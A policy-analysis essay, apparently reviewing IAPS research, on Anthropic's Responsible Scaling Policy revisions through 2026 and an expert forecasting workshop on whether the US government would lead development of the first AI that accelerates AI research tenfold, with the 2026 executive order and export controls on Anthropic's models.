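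The numerical thresholds solve only part of the problem. They are clear and stay fixed when other risks change, but two experts who disagree about the meaning of "significant" may disagree just as much about whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. A company could also pick a convenient estimate of its own risk as easily as a convenient baseline. The proposal still depends partly on a baseline, because someone must judge which catastrophes would not have happened without AI. Three months earlier, in his study of pathogen laboratories, Anderson-Samways had suggested that future AI might be too unpredictable for formal risk assessment.

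The numbers are more useful for showing how much risk society accepts elsewhere. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten still matters if the risk is 100 times the limit.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic revised the RSP eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Its changelog does not mention the IAPS report, so a match between a revision and a recommendation is not evidence that the report influenced Anthropic.

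The largest revision, version 3.0 of 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's promise to pause whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place, a commitment that IAPS had wanted other companies to copy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it fears that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had described a version of this problem in 2024, warning that customers of a company that paused might switch to a less responsible one. They suggested that companies coordinate their pauses.

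Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and pointed out that since its second version the RSP had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

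They also said that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or stop. This matters for the IAPS proposal because a numerical limit would leave that incentive in place as long as Anthropic estimated its own risk.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company did so in part on 30 November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

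### Have Anthropic and the law met the recommendations?

Anthropic has not adopted verifiable numerical thresholds. In version 3.4 of the policy, it describes dangerous abilities in words, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For future models, it now requires a "strong argument" that the risk is low, instead of listing safeguards for each ASL. It also now defines catastrophic risk by examples, such as existential threats, rather than by a number of deaths, so the IAPS limits no longer fit the policy's definition.

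Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but this has been hard to apply. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argued that both statements could be true because the first was about the direction of the company's research and the second was about a single model, but an outsider could hardly have checked what Anthropic told regulators.

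Anthropic's 2026 policy makes some progress on absolute risk by reporting it more openly. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and to admit when it is significant. But the policy also gives relative risk a larger part in the decision to go ahead. With approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too. The first RSP excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

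Anthropic now separates known from novel chemical and biological weapons in its risk categories, and has added automated research and sabotage by AI systems. But Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Cyber misuse was one of the two categories that IAPS had asked Anthropic to separate.

The RSP still does not require Anthropic to alert a government when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic does plan to share recommendations with policymakers about the most worrying routes to novel weapons, and it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. State law now fills part of the gap. According to Williams and Freund, California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January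 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

These duties are binding, which is more than IAPS asked of companies, but they require reports after particular incidents and every quarter. IAPS wanted a warning as soon as a model reached a given level of risk.

Outside checking has improved the most, though it still falls short of the recommendation. Anthropic must now obtain an external review when a Risk Report on a model that has crossed the automated research threshold leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers examine the company's evidence and reasoning and publish any disagreements. A separate organization checks about once a year whether Anthropic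 has followed its main procedures.

IAPS wanted outsiders to verify every test result from ASL-3 onwards. Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections, but the RSP does not require this verification. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had gone further than the policy and begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed including embedded evaluators and independent audits in future legislation.

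## Forecasting whether the US government will build the first highly advanced AI

Anderson-Samways's work on licensing and scaling policies covered AI built by private companies. He also studied whether the US government might build the first highly advanced system, a question he began working on at Rethink Priorities in 2023.

### Who controlled past inventions?

Anderson-Samways did not publish the 2023 research, but a research fellow later used his data in an online study. The fellow wanted a base rate for US government control of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across many kinds of task. A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. The data covered 27.5 inventions from 1886 to 2023. These included general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious projects that a scientific field had deliberately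 pursued, and "dual-use" technologies, which can do both good and harm.

The fellow treated the US government as in control if it could take at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying an invention. Several organisations had shared the work on some inventions, so the fellow counted these as fractions, with the computer, for example, as a third of a case of US control. The total was 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%. Anderson-Samways had supplied almost all of the labels, but the 28% is the fellow's figure because Anderson-Samways had also counted allied governments.

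The government controlled 35% of inventions made during the world wars or the Cold War (5.37 of 15.5) and 19% of those made in peacetime (2.33 of 12). The sample is so small that fewer than two more government-controlled inventions in peacetime would have closed the gap. Anderson-Samways also acknowledged that the comparison is mostly between the period from 1914 to the end of the Cold War and all other years, so something else about those decades might explain the difference. The government controlled 38% of the eight inventions that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale, compared with 24% of the cheaper ones.

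One commenter thought the labels were unreliable. The aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome both counted as having no government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the US government in the Second World War, and the government had started, largely funded and directed the genome work. The commenter also found the list arbitrary because it mixed broad fields such as nanotechnology with single virus experiments and left out neural networks.

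The fellow replied that the labels were imperfect but reasonable on average, and that Anderson-Samways had explained each one. For the aeroplane, he had looked at the Wright brothers, who did not work for the government when they invented it. The commenter answered that the same reasoning would already settle the question for AI, since academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The fellow conceded that nobody knew which step in developing AGI would prove crucial. The study noted that its data left out the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, and that it did not always date an "invention" to the same stage of development.

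The commenter's objection is serious because a government can take over a technology long after a private inventor has shown that it works. The 28% figure is also broader in scope than the 2025 forecasts, because its data included foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the US could hardly have controlled. The later work excluded foreign inventions.

### What would count as a government project

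In May 2025, Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who had also worked on the systematic search for regulatory precedents, published *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. The report replaced the general idea of control with a narrower test. Predictions about a government project varied widely at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, while the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

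Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked about a system they called AIR-10, which makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. An experiment could in principle identify such a system. Some research teams, chosen at random, would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which teams had used it would then compare the results. They accepted that nobody might run this test, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide.

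In a US-government-led project, the government had to decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquire the finished model, and be free to deploy its own copy. A company could do the daily work and keep a copy too. The relevant period ran from the start of training until the system reached the AIR-10 level, which avoided the earlier dispute about when an invention happens.

Two of their examples show how strict the test is. In one, the president can halt a company's training run but never does, and the company deploys the model as it likes. This fails the test because the government does not acquire the model. In the other, the government plays no part in training, but the law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities. This fails because the government does not control development.

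Anderson-Samways and Delaney added that a combination of the two examples could also meet the test. The test therefore covers more than AI that the government builds itself. A company might design, pay for and train a system with hardly any interference, and the system could still count as government-led if officials had the power to stop the training and received a copy to use as they wished.

### How the workshop worked

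Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants from relevant publications, think tanks, former officials and their professional networks. They invited 26, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

The three-hour workshop took place online. It followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing what others think. IDEA does not require them to agree. Peter Wildeford, the IAPS co-founder and a professional forecaster, taught participants how to express uncertainty in numbers. RAND, for which Anderson-Samways was doing contract work by June 2025, supplied the forecasting app, and RAND researcher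 Dulani Woods ran the session.

Participants first wrote down their estimates and reasons privately. The organisers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms and presented data on 35 past US innovations. After a discussion, participants gave their final estimates.

The data covered five reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AIR-10 in some way. Three were the kinds of technology that Anderson-Samways had used in 2023, and of these the government had led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 63% of the ambitious scientific ones and 57% of the dual-use ones. It had also led 78% of "megaprojects", which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP, but only 23% of notable past AI systems.

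### A one-in-three chance

On average, participants put the probability of a US-government-led project building the first AIR-10 at 34%. The forecasters' average was 28% and the policy experts' was 40%. Participants also divided the probability among five scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
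| Private contractor | One company voluntarily builds AIR-10 under a government contract | 9% |
| Government lab | One government laboratory does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build AIR-10 | 3% |
| Total | | 34% |

The total matches the headline figure, partly because most participants' own forecasts were consistent. For seven participants, the five estimates added up exactly to their overall forecast. The sum was within one percentage point for three others and eight points off for the last.

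The consortium scored highest partly because its definition was broad. Four participants also thought the government would prefer to use talent from several competing companies rather than pick a winner among them. Government laboratories scored low because they were far behind private companies in computing power and staff. Participants thought public opinion and lobbying made nationalisation and compulsion unlikely, though five said compulsion would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI.

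Participants estimated a 46% chance that a government project, if there were one, would be under the control of the military or an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Multiplying this by 34% gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project building the first AIR-10. The main argument for military control was that national security would probably be the reason for any such project. One participant cautioned that a military project might exclude the foreign researchers on whom leading AI companies depend.

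### Why participants went below the historical record

Participants could use an interactive tool to choose how much weight to give each reference class. With equal weights, it put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. This is higher than the plain average of the five percentages, 52%, because the tool used a regression. It estimated how much each feature, such as very high cost, raised or lowered the chance of government leadership, then used those estimates to predict the chance for a technology like AIR-10.

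The participants' final average was 25 points lower. Four of them expected the government to leave development to companies and play a supporting role, either on principle or because it lacked expertise. Four participants argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire the system after a company had finished it. One doubted that faster AI research would attract officials' attention, and another doubted that the government would spend enough to compete.

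These are good reasons to give past AI systems more weight than megaprojects. Most of the historical cases are technologies that private industry wasn't already spending heavily to build. However, three participants thought competition with China could outweigh these reasons, and one pointed out that a congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### How much weight can 34% bear?

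The participants were very unsure. Each gave a 90% interval, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined as the range likely to contain the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information. On average, the intervals for the probability of a government project ran from 11% to 61%.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney followed research which found that group forecasts gain little accuracy beyond six to 12 people. By that standard, their 11 participants were enough for a useful forecast. But the organisers chose this small group partly through their own contacts, so its members may share assumptions that a different group would not. Many of the policy experts came from defence, intelligence or related bodies. Their background gave them knowledge the forecasters lacked, but it may also have made a government project easier for them to imagine. Either effect may explain the 12-point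 gap between the two groups.

The workshop changed participants' estimates little on average, though eight people raised theirs because of the historical data. Anderson-Samways and Delaney reported that initial forecasts predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence of stable forecasts than it seems, since R² would also be 1 if everyone had added ten points. The researchers took the lack of convergence as a sign that the disagreement was hard to resolve. The three-hour workshop may have been too short, though forecasters and experts in a much longer tournament on existential risk did not converge much either.

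There is little evidence that such methods work over a decade. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cited two studies in which Delphi forecasts did well over long periods, and one study of individual forecasters that covered only slow-changing trends. They tried three other ways of combining the estimates and did not get dramatically different results, but no statistical method can correct a mistake that most participants share.

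The 34% also depends on a condition, that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by the end of 2035. The unconditional probability is lower:

P(government project builds the first AIR-10 in the US by 2035) = 0.34 × P(AIR-10 is first developed in the US by 2035)

If the chance of the condition being met were 50%, for instance, the result would be 17%. The single figure also averages over early and late arrival dates. Participants thought an early AIR-10 would leave the government too little time, so the forecast should fall as evidence for early arrival grows. Some such evidence has appeared, including Anthropic's statement to regulators in November 2026 that it had met its own, lower threshold for automated research.

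Anderson-Samways and Delaney recommended preparing for both private and government development, and their advice would be much the same if the true probability were 20% or 50% rather than 34%. They favoured measures that would help in either case, such as protecting models and research secrets from theft. They also worried that confident predictions of a US project could lead other countries to start their own.

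No later forecast appears to repeat the workshop's question. The closest is a market on Manifold, a prediction site where users bet play money, titled *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030?* The probability was 21% in one undated copy of the page and 37% in another, which is probably older. To resolve yes, the market requires the government to have dominant managerial authority over OpenAI or its main technologies. Unlike the workshop's question, it concerns one company, has an earlier deadline, does not depend on AIR-10, and would count a takeover after training had finished. We therefore cannot use it to judge whether the workshop's estimate was too high or too low.

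### US government control over frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the government took much more control over frontier AI, but did not start a project of the kind discussed at the workshop. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

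Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

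The executive order meets neither condition for a US-government-led project. It gives officials no power to start or stop training, and it gives them early access to a model under agreed limits on use and disclosure, rather than a copy of their own to deploy freely. The order is weaker than the example of a law that makes companies share their models, because participation is voluntary and access is temporary.

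The export controls do not count either, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney had excluded cases in which the government only regulates how a company deploys its model. The controls restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and the government acquired nothing through them.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the two measures amount to licensing. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together did. His best evidence is that, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and released the model widely only after the administration agreed. Conner thought the treatment of Anthropic had made such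 requests hard to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise called the order an involuntary approval system in practice.

The legal basis is less clear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish its directive to Anthropic. Another Just Security analysis argued that courts would quickly block a permit system without a plausible statutory basis, and the executive order names no such statute. By October the administration had still not released the voluntary framework. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

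Even if Conner is right, the government has been controlling release, not development. Anderson-Samways had wanted controls to apply earlier, since his study of pathogen laboratories favoured licences from the start of research.

Events in 2026 support some of the workshop's reasoning. Officials reacted to models' hacking abilities, which fits one participant's expectation that faster AI research would attract little attention. Under the executive order, a system with modest cyber abilities could reach the AIR-10 level without qualifying for early access, though that combination seems unlikely. The government also left training to private companies, as several participants had predicted.

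The case for giving legal compulsion only 3% now looks somewhat weaker. Participants thought the political climate ruled out coercing AI companies, yet a year later the administration forced one to withdraw its best models. But forbidding a company to distribute a model is far easier than making it build one, and two participants had noted that companies already trying to build AIR-10 would not need to be forced. To turn the 2026 arrangements into a US-government-led project, officials would need authority over training runs and their own copy of the finished system.
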